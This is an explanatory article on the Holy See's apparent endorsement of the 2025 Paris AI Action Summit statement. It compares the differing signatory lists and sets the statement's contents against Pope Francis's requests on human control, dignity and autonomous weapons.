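# The Holy See's endorsement of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit statement

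## The Holy See, the Paris summit and the statement

On 11 February 2025, the closing day of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the French presidency (the Élysée) published a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* and listed "Vatican" among the signatories. The lists published on 11 February include the Vatican, but a 61-country version kept by the Icelandic government does not. The statement sets out the signatories' shared political intentions and is not legally binding. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

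### The Holy See and Vatican City State

People use "Vatican" to mean either of two bodies with separate standing in international law. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope. Vatican City State is the territory in Rome that he rules, with about 49 hectares and roughly 700 citizens according to *Leo XIV issues new Fundamental Law*, an article on the Catholic news site The Pillar. The Holy See's diplomacy goes back to the fourth century, whereas the State dates from the Lateran Treaty, which Italy and the Holy See signed on 11 February 1929. *Our History*, an account by the Holy See's Mission to the United Nations, describes the territory as "almost a pedestal" for the Holy See's wider authority.

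The Holy See can join international agreements because states accept it as a legal person in its own right, able to conclude treaties as the legal equal of a state and to exchange ambassadors. Its UN mission counts full diplomatic relations with 183 of the UN's 193 member countries. The UN General Assembly's *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004) lists it as a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the Geneva Conventions and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Since it can join binding treaties like these, it has no legal difficulty in joining a declaration that creates no duties. The Holy See has been an Observer State at the UN since 1964. Its delegates may speak in the General Assembly's general debate and reply to others, but they may not vote. According to the mission, the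 Holy See chose this status over full membership mainly to stay neutral in specific political disputes.

Vatican City State also has legal personality. Its current constitution, the *Legge Fondamentale dello Stato della Città del Vaticano* (Fundamental Law, 2026), makes the State and its legal order distinct from the Roman Curia (the Holy See's administration) and from the Holy See's other institutions (Article 2). Under Article 6, the pope represents the State in relations with other states and in concluding treaties, acting through the Secretariat of State, the Holy See's diplomatic office. The president of the Governorate, the State's civil administration, represents it in all other cases. The 2023 law, in force at the time of the Paris summit, divided representation in the same way, as Vatican City State's *Diplomatic relations* records.

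The Holy See and Vatican City State were both represented in Geneva in July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, was holding its AI for Good Global Summit in parallel with the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a yearly UN meeting on digital policy. On 8 July Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, read a message on behalf of Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, at the opening of AI for Good. His mission also organised a panel that day. Those attending included a separate delegation from Vatican City State, led by Sister Raffaella Petrini, president of the Governorate, according to the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Holy See brings Magnifica Humanitas to the AI for Good Summit* (2026).

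The next morning Petrini spoke at the WSIS ministerial roundtable for the State in its own name. Her address, which the State published as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Never Purely a Technical Matter* (2026), called for legal frameworks that guarantee independent oversight, and for clear responsibility at each stage from a system's design to its use. She added that prudence might require slower adoption. The Governorate's director of telecommunications and a member of the Governorate's AI commission accompanied her, according to Vatican City State's *W.S.I.S. Forum 2026 and AI For Good* (2026). The State runs a postal service and a telecommunications network. It has belonged to the ITU since 1932, according to Vatican City State's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and the Human Person* (2026).

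UN documents also make this distinction. They use "Holy See" except in texts about the ITU and the Universal Postal Union, where the correct term is "Vatican City State". In practice, usage varies. A table from the Secretariat of State in Vatican City State's *Partecipation in International Organizations* lists the Holy See as the ITU member, "also on behalf of Vatican City State". The agenda in the ITU's *Ministerial Roundtable* gives Petrini's country as "Vatican", and she referred at one point to "the Vatican Delegation".

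The one-word entry on the French list therefore leaves it unclear which body France meant, but the Holy See is the more natural reading. A declaration negotiated among governments falls under relations with other states, which the Secretariat of State handles whether the pope is acting for the Church or for Vatican City.

### The summit

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The British had called theirs the AI Safety Summit, and the change of name for Paris was deliberate. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, interprets "action" largely as adoption. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI, and the programme centred on innovation and investment, together with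 culture, the environment and access for poorer countries.

The Paris summit was also much larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people representing 30 countries. The wider guest list helped France attract investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. CSIS judged that the wider guest list also made agreement harder. The Paris statement still had far more signatories than the Bletchley declaration (29) or Seoul's (11).

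### What the signatories agreed

Governments had nearly settled the wording before the delegates arrived. On 6 February the European Union's member states finished voting, all in favour of the European Commission endorsing the text on the Union's behalf. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), the notice of that vote, classifies the statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft dated 7 February, is almost identical to the version France published four days later.

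The published text has six numbered paragraphs. A footnote to the title restricts it to civil applications of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so it does not cover military AI.

Paragraph 1 ties the summit to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to the principle that countries should own their transition strategies. It also lists the three principles behind the summit's actions: science, solutions (with a focus on open AI models that comply with national frameworks) and policy standards. In paragraph 2, the signatories describe their approach as open to many kinds of participant and expect it to make AI ethical, safe, trustworthy and centred on people and their rights. They stress that it is urgent to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacities.

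Paragraph 3 is the longest. It begins with an acknowledgement of existing work on AI at the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and the G20. Six priorities follow, which the copy posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) gives in the same words:

- making AI accessible, so as to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, taking international frameworks into account;
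- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance.

"Safe" is one of seven adjectives here. The priorities are also broad enough for governments with very different AI policies to accept, and both China and the EU's member states signed.

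The most concrete measure in the same paragraph is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, intended to support existing public and private projects and reduce the fragmentation between them. The platform is to help with data, model development, audit, computing power, talent and financing. Pope Francis had asked for something of this kind in his message to the summit, which the Vatican (2025) published on 7 February. A footnote lists nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The Vatican is not one of them, and signing the statement did not make a government a member. Italy voted for the text but attached a declaration reserving its decision on joining, because too few details about the platform were available.

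The signatories note that they discussed AI's energy consumption "at a Summit for the first time". They list modest results: shared knowledge to foster investment in sustainable systems, an international discussion on AI and the environment, a showcase for energy-saving AI, and an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency. The English text refers to "welcoming" the observatory, while the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), translated from the English, uses the verb *créer* (to create). On the labour market, the signatories recognise a need for better shared knowledge and propose a network of observatories to anticipate AI's effects on workplaces, training and education. The text sets no budget or deadline for any of these measures.

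In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories call for a global reflection on many subjects, including safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection, intellectual property and international humanitarian law. The last of these fits a little oddly with the footnote on civil uses, since it governs armed conflict. Participants also reaffirm their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both are UN processes outlined in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly had already adopted. Paragraph 4 also contains the only sentence whose meaning changed after the draft of 7 February. In the draft, the signatories said they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they only take note of efforts and discussions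 in other international forums.

The statement covers trust and safety in the three sentences of paragraph 5. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on progress in both. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency. They make no new safety commitment and do not mention loss of human control over advanced systems, a prominent topic at side events around the summit. Because the statement does mention safety, CSIS's observation that safety seems to have disappeared from the official documents is slightly overstated, but it is fair given the lack of new substance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei,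 chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Paragraph 6 lists the next meetings where the signatories intend to follow up, including a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Thailand and the 2025 edition of AI for Good in Geneva.

### The American and British refusals

In a same-day Reuters report, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill wrote that the United States had given no immediate reason for not signing the statement. CSIS later cited reports that the United States was uneasy with the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance made the administration's public case in a speech at the summit (*Remarks*, 2025). He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative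 industry" and insisted that American AI must stay free of ideological bias.

News reports on the refusal, such as *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), took Vance's speech as a statement of American reservations. Its objections match the Paris statement only loosely. Vance specifically criticized two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the General Data Protection Regulation on privacy. The Paris statement mentions neither and regulates nothing. He objected to the direction of policy he associated with European governments, which made a text on inclusive and sustainable AI easy to decline.

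Britain, by contrast, objected that the text left too much out. The government said that it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a fellow peer in July. Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, added that British officials had worked on the wording with the French team throughout but had not agreed on all parts of it. She also noted that the UK had signed other texts at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's impact on the workforce.

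Few observers found the British government's explanation complete. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Others suspected that Britain was deferring to Washington. Downing Street denied this, and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a spokesperson saying the decision was "about our own national interest". The security objection has some basis in the statement. Besides military uses, national security covers cyberattacks and the criminal misuse of civil systems, which the signatories hardly addressed beyond the general words "safe" and "secure".

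## Which lists of signatories name the Vatican, and what signing meant

Neither France nor the Holy See appears to have explained why the Vatican is on the lists of 11 February 2025 but not on the Icelandic government's version.

### The versions compared

The Élysée's first English release has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are for countries, but Estonia appears twice in a row, so the list names 57 countries. Cambodia is missing. "Vatican" is entry 58. Fifteen organisations follow, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the Paris university Sciences Po.

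The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), bears the same date. It adds Cambodia and removes the second entry for Estonia, so the total remains 58 countries and the Vatican's number in the list is unchanged. Of the fifteen organisations, only the European Union and the African Union Commission remain. The copy posted by the Prime Minister of Canada has the same 60 names. The version on the Icelandic government's site lists 61 countries and the same two organisations.

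| Version | Countries | Vatican | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English release (Élysée) | 57 (58 entries, with Estonia twice and no Cambodia) | Yes, entry 58 | 15 organisations |
| French release (Élysée) | 58 | Yes, entry 58 | European Union, African Union Commission |
| Canadian copy (Prime Minister of Canada) | 58 | Yes, entry 58 | European Union, African Union Commission |
| Icelandic government's copy | 61 | No | European Union, African Union Commission |

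The Icelandic copy includes six countries that are missing from the French release: Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Moldova. It leaves out South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican, which are in the French release. This brings the total from 58 in the French release to 61 in the Icelandic copy.

Late signatures easily explain the six additions, but they cannot explain the three missing names. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the Élysée told journalists on 11 February that more countries might still sign. The additions also suggest that the Icelandic copy is the later one, since Iceland itself was not on the lists of 11 February.

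News outlets were reporting 61 signatory countries by 12 February. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), from an Algerian broadcaster, cited a statement from the Élysée. The Emirati state news agency WAM gave the same number that morning in Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), although the United Arab Emirates is not on the 61-country list that Iceland keeps.

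This early count makes a copying error in Reykjavik unlikely. If an Icelandic official had accidentally deleted three names, the French original would have had 64 countries, and the Élysée would presumably have given the press that number. The shorter list was also still circulating on 12 February, when the press-release service CNW (2025) distributed the 58-country version, which includes the Vatican. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* also names the Vatican, and its figure of 60 matches those 58 countries plus the two bodies.

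Three lists that name the Vatican have a common origin. The first English release puts "the Netherlands" under T, between Thailand and the UAE, and the Canadian copy does the same. So does the French version, a translation that keeps the English order throughout (Germany comes after France). The agreement among the three lists therefore shows only that the Vatican was on France's own list on 11 February.

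All three lists use "Vatican" and not "Holy See". Whoever revised the list after the first release changed "South Korea" to "Republic of Korea" and "European Commission (and the 27 member states)" to "European Union", but left "Vatican" as it was. The label was more likely the French staff's shorthand than the signatory's own choice, and it does not show whether the Secretariat of State had sent its agreement.

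### Why the name might be missing

Other governments confirmed their own signatures, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources did in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025). No comparable announcement from the Holy See has come to light, nor has any denial that it signed.

The Holy See published the pope's message to the summit in its press office bulletin of 11 February. Francis (2025), in *Message of the Holy Father Francis*, addressed President Macron and praised his initiative, but a greeting to the host is not an endorsement of the final text. Catholic newspapers also focused on the message, and National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis to Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) and National Catholic Reporter's *Pope* (2025) both took their headlines from the pope's words. The National Catholic Reporter article includes a photograph of Bishop Paul Tighe,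 secretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, on a summit panel about work. His presence is weak evidence that the Holy See signed, since the American vice president also attended and the United States did not sign.

France may have listed the Vatican too early. The presidency published the names on the closing day, while it was still expecting others, and the first version contained obvious errors. Officials may have taken a friendly message or informal approval as consent, then removed the Vatican, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates because they had not given a final answer. The correction made on 11 February is weak evidence against this, because somebody checked the list closely enough to notice Cambodia and Estonia but left the Vatican in place.

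Alternatively, the Holy See may have withdrawn. If the 61 countries reported in the press on 12 February are the same 61 on the Icelandic copy, it would have had to withdraw within about a day. Nothing public suggests a reason. The pope had just praised the summit, and the text imposed no obligations. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates would also have had to withdraw in that time, and the three have no obvious objection in common. However, a government can withdraw from a non-binding text by telephone, so the lack of any record is weaker evidence against withdrawal than it would be for a treaty.

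A clerical error in Paris is also possible. The French press office had already left out Cambodia, and it could have dropped three names while adding six. But South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican were entries 48, 55 and 58, so one careless deletion would not have removed all three without also removing the names between them. The Élysée would also have had to repeat the mistake in its public count.

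France's current web page might help settle this, but the only available description of it is a machine-made catalogue entry from April 2026, which is poor evidence. In that entry, the Élysée's page lists "60+" states plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. That fits 61 countries better than 58, but it would fit equally well if France had since restored the missing names.

No source supports any of these explanations, and the available evidence is not enough to choose between them. The Vatican is on the host's original list of signatories but not on a later list, which is apparently also French in origin. A dated record of changes would have prevented the problem. India provided one after the next summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the announcement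 gave the total on 21 February (88) and named the three countries that had joined since.

### What an endorsement commits a party to

The EU classifies the statement as a non-binding instrument in the notice from the Council of the European Union, which is the best official evidence of the statement's legal force. Courts cannot enforce such a text, and parliaments do not have to ratify it. A government that ignores it does not break international law, though it may embarrass itself.

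The EU treated its endorsement as a formal decision. The written vote opened on 5 February and closed at 19:09 the next day, after the Council's secretariat had extended it twice. The Holy See has no equivalent public procedure, so there is no vote or notice to check against the French list.

The statement's form also fits a political text rather than a treaty. It has no terms for joining or leaving, no effective date, and no body to check whether signatories keep their commitments. The first English release puts Hugging Face and a European consumer organisation in the same numbered list as China and Germany, and companies and associations cannot become parties to a treaty between states.

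The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, by contrast, is legally binding on parties that ratify it. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Parties must ensure that people affected by an AI system can get enough information to challenge its decisions, can complain to an authority, and are told when they are dealing with a machine. Parties must also repeatedly assess risks to human rights and democracy, and a Conference of the Parties reviews how well they carry out the treaty. The convention has large exceptions, including national defence and most research.

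Signing that convention starts a process that can lead to legal duties, whereas the Paris statement had no further step after signing. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists signature, ratification, entry into force and renunciation in separate columns. Of the 21 signatories, only the EU has ratified the convention, which has not entered into force. Canada and Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the same day their names appeared under the Paris statement.

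Endorsing the statement would mean that the Holy See publicly supports its six priorities and the general promises that go with them. It would not require Vatican City State to change any law.

### A weak text with many signatories

Critics argued that the statement was easy to sign because it required so little. *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, an opinion column in Deccan Herald, compares it with the results of Bletchley and Seoul, where large AI companies made specific commitments to have their systems tested with a new network of government safety institutes. The column says Paris produced only "hazy goals" such as trustworthy AI, and calls it "mind-boggling" that even these were too much for the United States.

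The comparison is slightly unfair, because companies made the earlier commitments and the Paris statement is mainly a declaration by governments. But governments can also make specific promises, such as to fund testing or to require companies to report on it, and these signatories made none on safety. The criticism is therefore hard to rebut as a judgement of the statement's wording.

Supporters of the text could answer that the number and variety of signatories mattered more. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the general case in a speech on AI published by the UN. He said that a few companies and countries hold the power of AI while most developing nations are "left out in the cold". He warned that this concentration could deepen geopolitical divisions, and he offered the UN as the place to work on the problem together. Even strict agreements among a small group of rich countries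 do not address this concern.

On this measure the Paris statement did fairly well. The co-hosts obtained China's signature, as Hallam reported on the day, and the 58-country list also includes Indonesia, Brazil and seven African states, including Djibouti and Senegal. The Council of Europe's convention, the only binding AI treaty in early 2025, has much firmer content and a narrower membership. No African country has signed it, and neither have China and India. Strong wording may not explain the difference, since a European organisation drafted the convention with a limited group of outside states.

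The New Delhi summit a year later took the broad approach further. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), as did Britain, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement but accepted this one, which was also non-binding and about sharing the benefits of AI. The declaration emphasises respect for national sovereignty, among other points, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and this may have made it easier for Washington to accept.

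Fortune nevertheless described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and reported that some who had hoped for a real shift in AI governance left with mixed feelings. Two summits of broad declarations had brought rivals into the same process but had not moved them towards firmer obligations. One can reasonably argue for signing such texts to keep everyone talking, but there is little reason to expect them to change what governments or companies do.

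### The Holy See and other AI agreements

The Holy See has not signed the Council of Europe's convention, although it helped draft it as one of the organisation's five observer states. It appears neither on the Council of Europe's list nor in the Dutch Treaty Database, where the latest signature is Albania's on 15 June 2026. Observer states can sign, as Canada, Japan and the United States have done; Mexico, the fifth observer, has not. San Marino, another very small state surrounded by Italy, signed on the first day. The Holy See was not one of the three late additions to the New Delhi Declaration (Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala), and whether it was among the first 88 endorsers is unconfirmed. Whether it endorsed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 is also unconfirmed. The Holy See is unlikely to have stayed out of the convention because it opposes international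 rules. At a conference in the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Leo XIV called for international oversight of AI, clear lines of responsibility and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*.

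## What the pope and his delegation asked for, compared with the text

Whether or not the Holy See signed the Paris statement, its requests to the summit are on record, mainly in a letter from Pope Francis to President Macron. The statement closely matches several of them but leaves out the pope's first concern, human control over AI systems.

### The delegation

Archbishop Paul Gallagher and Bishop Paul Tighe represented the Vatican in Paris, according to the Catholic News Service story in National Catholic Reporter. Gallagher is Secretary for Relations with States, in effect the Holy See's foreign minister. He works in the Secretariat of State, which would normally have handled a signature. Tighe has been second in command of the Dicastery for Culture and Education since 2022. The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work* describes him as a key link between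 the Vatican and Silicon Valley. In 2016 he attended the first of the Minerva Dialogues, which have since become yearly closed meetings between technology executives and senior Catholic officials.

No public record of what either man said at the summit has been found, and Catholic media disagree about which of them spoke. National Catholic Register lists Gallagher as a guest speaker on a panel called "Harnessing AI for the Future of Work" on 10 February. National Catholic Reporter published a French foreign ministry photograph of that panel, with a caption that identifies Tighe at the far right. The photograph is the better evidence, since the other report may rest on a programme that later changed, but the two men could both have taken part. An account of the day by the ILO, the UN's labour agency, covers its director-general's remarks on work and mentions no Vatican speaker.

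The nearest record of Tighe's views on the subject is *Vatican official warns of AI's hidden costs to environment, work and society* (Mac Donald, 2025), which reports on an address and interview he gave in Dublin six months later, in August. Tighe objected to the argument that job losses will not matter because AI will create enough wealth to support people without work. He called this "a very unilateral way of thinking about work", since people also find meaning, identity and company in their jobs. The Paris signatories wanted AI to improve productivity, skills and working conditions, but they did not discuss what people might lose if they had an income but no job.

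Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, also travelled to Paris for the summit, although Catholic News Service does not list him as a representative. In an interview with Vatican media, which Periódico Avenida (2025) republished in Spanish, he called for shared rules for AI and said that rules had little value unless politicians and the large technology companies helped to write them. He criticised Europe's existing rules on this ground, which is a little odd because the EU's governments and elected parliament had passed its AI law. He also warned that technological inequality could cause conflicts perhaps worse than nuclear ones. The Paris statement offered the broad participation he hoped for but did not set any rules.

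### The message to President Macron

The Holy See released the pope's letter on 11 February, but copies of it carry different dates. The English text on the Vatican's website, Pope Francis's *Message of the Holy Father to the President of Republic of France* (2025), is dated 6 February. The French text, *Message de Sa Sainteté le Pape François au Président de la République* (2025), and the press office's English copy are dated 7 February.

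Francis began by repeating a demand he had made at the G7 meeting in Puglia in June 2024, when he urged leaders to protect "a space for proper human control" over the choices that AI programs make. Without such control, he told Macron, AI could threaten human dignity. Only weeks earlier, in a message to the World Economic Forum in Davos, he had asked that AI promote human dignity and never violate it, as Vatican News' *Pope to World Economic Forum* (2025) reports.

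Francis also feared that AI could shape people's understanding of the world by favouring whatever numbers and fixed categories can express, excluding other kinds of truth and imposing a uniform culture. He contrasted this with the "heart", a theme of his 2024 encyclical *Dilexit nos* and of the French philosopher Blaise Pascal. He wrote that algorithms can be used to mislead people, but that the heart, where their deepest feelings lie, can never deceive. This is doubtful as psychology, because sincere feelings often mislead people. His more defensible point is that people cannot calculate what their lives are for. He also asked participants to accept the French philosopher Jacques Maritain's principle that love is worth more than intelligence.

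These passages were unlikely to shape a text that governments had to agree on. The rest of the letter is more practical. Francis wanted AI to help protect the environment, and he wanted attention paid to the energy it consumes. He asked that the poor have a voice in debates on regulation, and he supported a public-interest platform that would help every nation to develop and to protect its languages and cultures. He hoped that future summits would look more closely at AI's effects on human relationships, information and education. He said the fundamental question was whether people were becoming better amid these advances, meaning more mature, more responsible and more open to those in need.

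### Requests and results

The table compares the letter's main requests with the wording of the Paris statement.

| Francis's request | Paris statement | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A public-interest AI platform | A Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator | Close |
| Attention to AI's energy use | Shared knowledge, an energy observatory and a showcase for efficient AI | Close |
| AI as a tool for development and against poverty | Help for developing countries to build AI capacities; no mention of poverty | Close |
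| Protection of local languages and cultures | "Linguistic diversity" as a subject for global reflection; no mention of culture | Partial |
| A voice for the poor in debates on regulation | "Inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" on governance | Partial |
| More attention to relationships, information and education at future summits | A promise on information integrity; one mention of education, linked to jobs; nothing on relationships | Slight |
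| Protection of human dignity | "Human rights based" and "human-centric" AI | Indirect |
| Human control over AI's choices | Nothing | None |

The platform is the closest match, but France had planned it before Pope Francis wrote his letter. It is in the Élysée text that the Council of the European Union circulated to member states on 7 February, and according to its cover note, only the title had changed since the previous version. The platform must have been in that version too, because Italy reserved its decision on joining it in a vote that closed on 6 February, the earliest date on any copy of the pope's letter.

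His wording suggests that he or his staff knew about the plan. The French letter refers to *une plate-forme d'intérêt public sur l'intelligence artificielle*, which is very close to the platform's official name. The two versions differ slightly in tone. In French he wishes for the summit to make progress towards the platform, whereas in English he trusts that it will work for one.

The passages on energy, linguistic diversity and developing countries were also in the draft, so the letter cannot be the reason for them either. The only substantive later change, about mapping AI governance, is unrelated to the pope's requests. Vatican diplomats could have commented on earlier drafts, as British officials did, but there is no public evidence that they did.

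The pope's support still had some value for France, since the public-interest platform needed partners and money. Nukta's *Paris summit grapples with real-world impact of AI* (2025) reports that a partnership called Current AI launched at the summit with $400 million in initial funding. The Holy See was not a founding member of the platform and offered it only moral support.

The pope's aims for the platform were also more specific than the signatories'. He wanted all peoples to contribute to the data behind AI systems, so that it would reflect human diversity. The signatories promised help with data and model development, which could serve this purpose, but they did not connect the platform with languages or cultures. They mentioned linguistic diversity later, in a long list of governance topics, but proposed no project for it there.

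Francis also wanted poorer people to take part in decisions about regulation, whereas the signatories described developing countries mainly as recipients of assistance. The signatories did call for inclusive dialogue and wanted the platform to serve the public interest "of all, for all and by all", but they did not say how poor or marginalised people would take part.

Francis requested no particular measure on energy, so the signatories went further than he had asked. Tighe later took a harder line in Dublin, warning against "techno optimism" about AI as a solution to the environmental crisis. He pointed to the water that cools data centres and the raw materials that companies extract from vulnerable regions, neither of which the statement covers.

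Its thin treatment of relationships and education is not a refusal, because Francis had addressed that request to future summits.

### Whether "human-centric" can stand in for dignity

The word "dignity" does not appear in the statement. The nearest equivalents are in paragraph 2, where the signatories expect their approach to make AI "human rights based" and "human-centric".

Dignity, in the Catholic sense of an equal worth that does not depend on ability or usefulness, limits how anyone may treat a person, which "human-centric" does not clearly do. A government could automate its welfare decisions, wrongly reject some applicants, serve most people faster and still call the system human-centric. Other institutions use nearly the same term for very different purposes. At the summit, the ILO's director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, called for a "human-centred approach" that would improve productivity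 and workers' well-being. The Holy See later used "human-centered" at the UN Security Council in a speech against machines that make life-and-death decisions. It evidently does not object to the term, but in that speech it also named dignity and set out specific limits.

"Human rights based" is a much better substitute. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights opens by recognising the "inherent dignity" of all people. Rights also protect individuals when a majority would benefit from violating those rights. A Vatican diplomat could reasonably have accepted the phrase as covering most of what dignity requires in law.

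Its position in the text weakens it, however, because neither term appears in the six priorities in paragraph 3. None of the adjectives there, from "open" to "trustworthy", refers to people or rights. Human rights appear again in paragraph 4, but only as one of the subjects for global reflection.

Neither term requires human control. A bank's AI system might treat every applicant lawfully without any employee reviewing its choices. The Catholic Herald's *Vatican calls for end to 'killer robots' arms race* (2025) reports that Archbishop Balestrero, the Holy See's envoy in Geneva, explains the need for human control by distinguishing a choice from a decision. He describes a decision as a human act that involves weighing ethical considerations such as dignity. On this view, a machine can select an option but cannot decide, so people must keep control of serious matters even if the machine makes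 fewer mistakes.

Critics of that position could reply that human reviewers are often biased or careless, and that knowing a human made a bad decision does little to help the person it harmed. This reply is somewhat persuasive for routine decisions, but it does not settle who should be held responsible for a mistake, which the signatories did not address.

The Paris statement could have included human control without introducing a new idea, since UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics already covers human oversight as well as human dignity. Paragraph 3 of the statement acknowledges that recommendation, but this is much weaker than repeating its demands.

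### Autonomous weapons

The Holy See's demand for human control is most specific about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Paris statement applies only to civil uses of AI, so it does not cover these weapons.

The Holy See had taken its position well before the Paris summit. In 2018 Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Balestrero's predecessor in Geneva, supported a ban on such weapons at a UN conference. Balestrero later called for a moratorium on developing them and for international agreements on their use. The Catholic Herald's report of his speech is dated June 2025, but it describes Josep Borrell as the EU's top foreign policy official, a post he left in 2024, so the speech was probably given in 2024. Balestrero supported his case with the same sentence about "proper human control" that Francis later quoted in his letter to Macron.

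In an undated speech to a UN disarmament committee, apparently from autumn 2024, the Holy See Mission welcomed the UN Secretary-General's proposal that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control or supervision.

The Holy See repeated its demands at the UN Security Council on 25 September 2025, seven months after the summit. Gallagher gave the speech, according to the title of a copy posted online, *Archbishop Gallagher delivers statement at the United Nations Security Council Open Debate* (2025). In the text from the Holy See Mission (2025), the Holy See called for an immediate moratorium on the development or use of these weapons and for a legally binding instrument to keep life-and-death decisions under "meaningful human control". It argued that the weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It also warned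 of an arms race in military AI, including in space and missile defence, and of unknown risks from adding AI to nuclear command and control. Leo XIV was still asking for a ban at the end of October 2026.

The summit produced a separate text on this subject, the Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems, as HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky* records. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 26 of 60 countries agreed to it, including Bulgaria, Chile, Greece, Italy, Malta and Portugal. These numbers may be unreliable, because the article also says Britain refused all three of the summit texts it describes, including one on labour, whereas the British minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that Britain had signed a text on AI's impact on the workforce.

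It is unconfirmed whether the Holy See joined the weapons declaration. Its absence from a list of six names doesn't show that it declined, and it had campaigned on the subject for years. If the figure of 26 is right, fewer than half of the countries were willing to endorse restrictions on military AI. France would probably have lost many signatures by including such restrictions in the main statement, which helps to explain the civil-use footnote.

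### Follow-up at the UN

The Holy See took part in at least two of the later meetings and UN processes that the signatories had named.

The earlier one was the 2025 AI for Good summit in Geneva, where Balestrero read a message on behalf of Leo XIV, Francis having died in April. The message called for an assessment of AI's ethical implications as systems become more able to adapt and make technical decisions by themselves, according to Vatican City State (2025). Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV* (2025) reports that Leo also said responsibility for the ethical use of AI begins with those who develop and manage it but extends to users. The Paris statement does not divide responsibility in this way.

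The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a better test of whether the signatories' words had any effect. The panel first met in early March 2026, according to Scoop's *How AI Is Already Reshaping Working Conditions* (2026). The Paris statement deserves little credit for the panel, because the Global Digital Compact had already provided for it. As an observer, the Holy See had no vote on the compact or on the resolution that set out the panel's mission.

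On 19 June 2026 the Holy See's delegation in New York attended the first interactive dialogue with the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Holy See Mission (2026) welcomed the panel's task of producing evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and impacts. It argued that governments should regard such work as "an act of responsibility" rather than an obstacle to progress, because technology was changing much faster than laws and safeguards.

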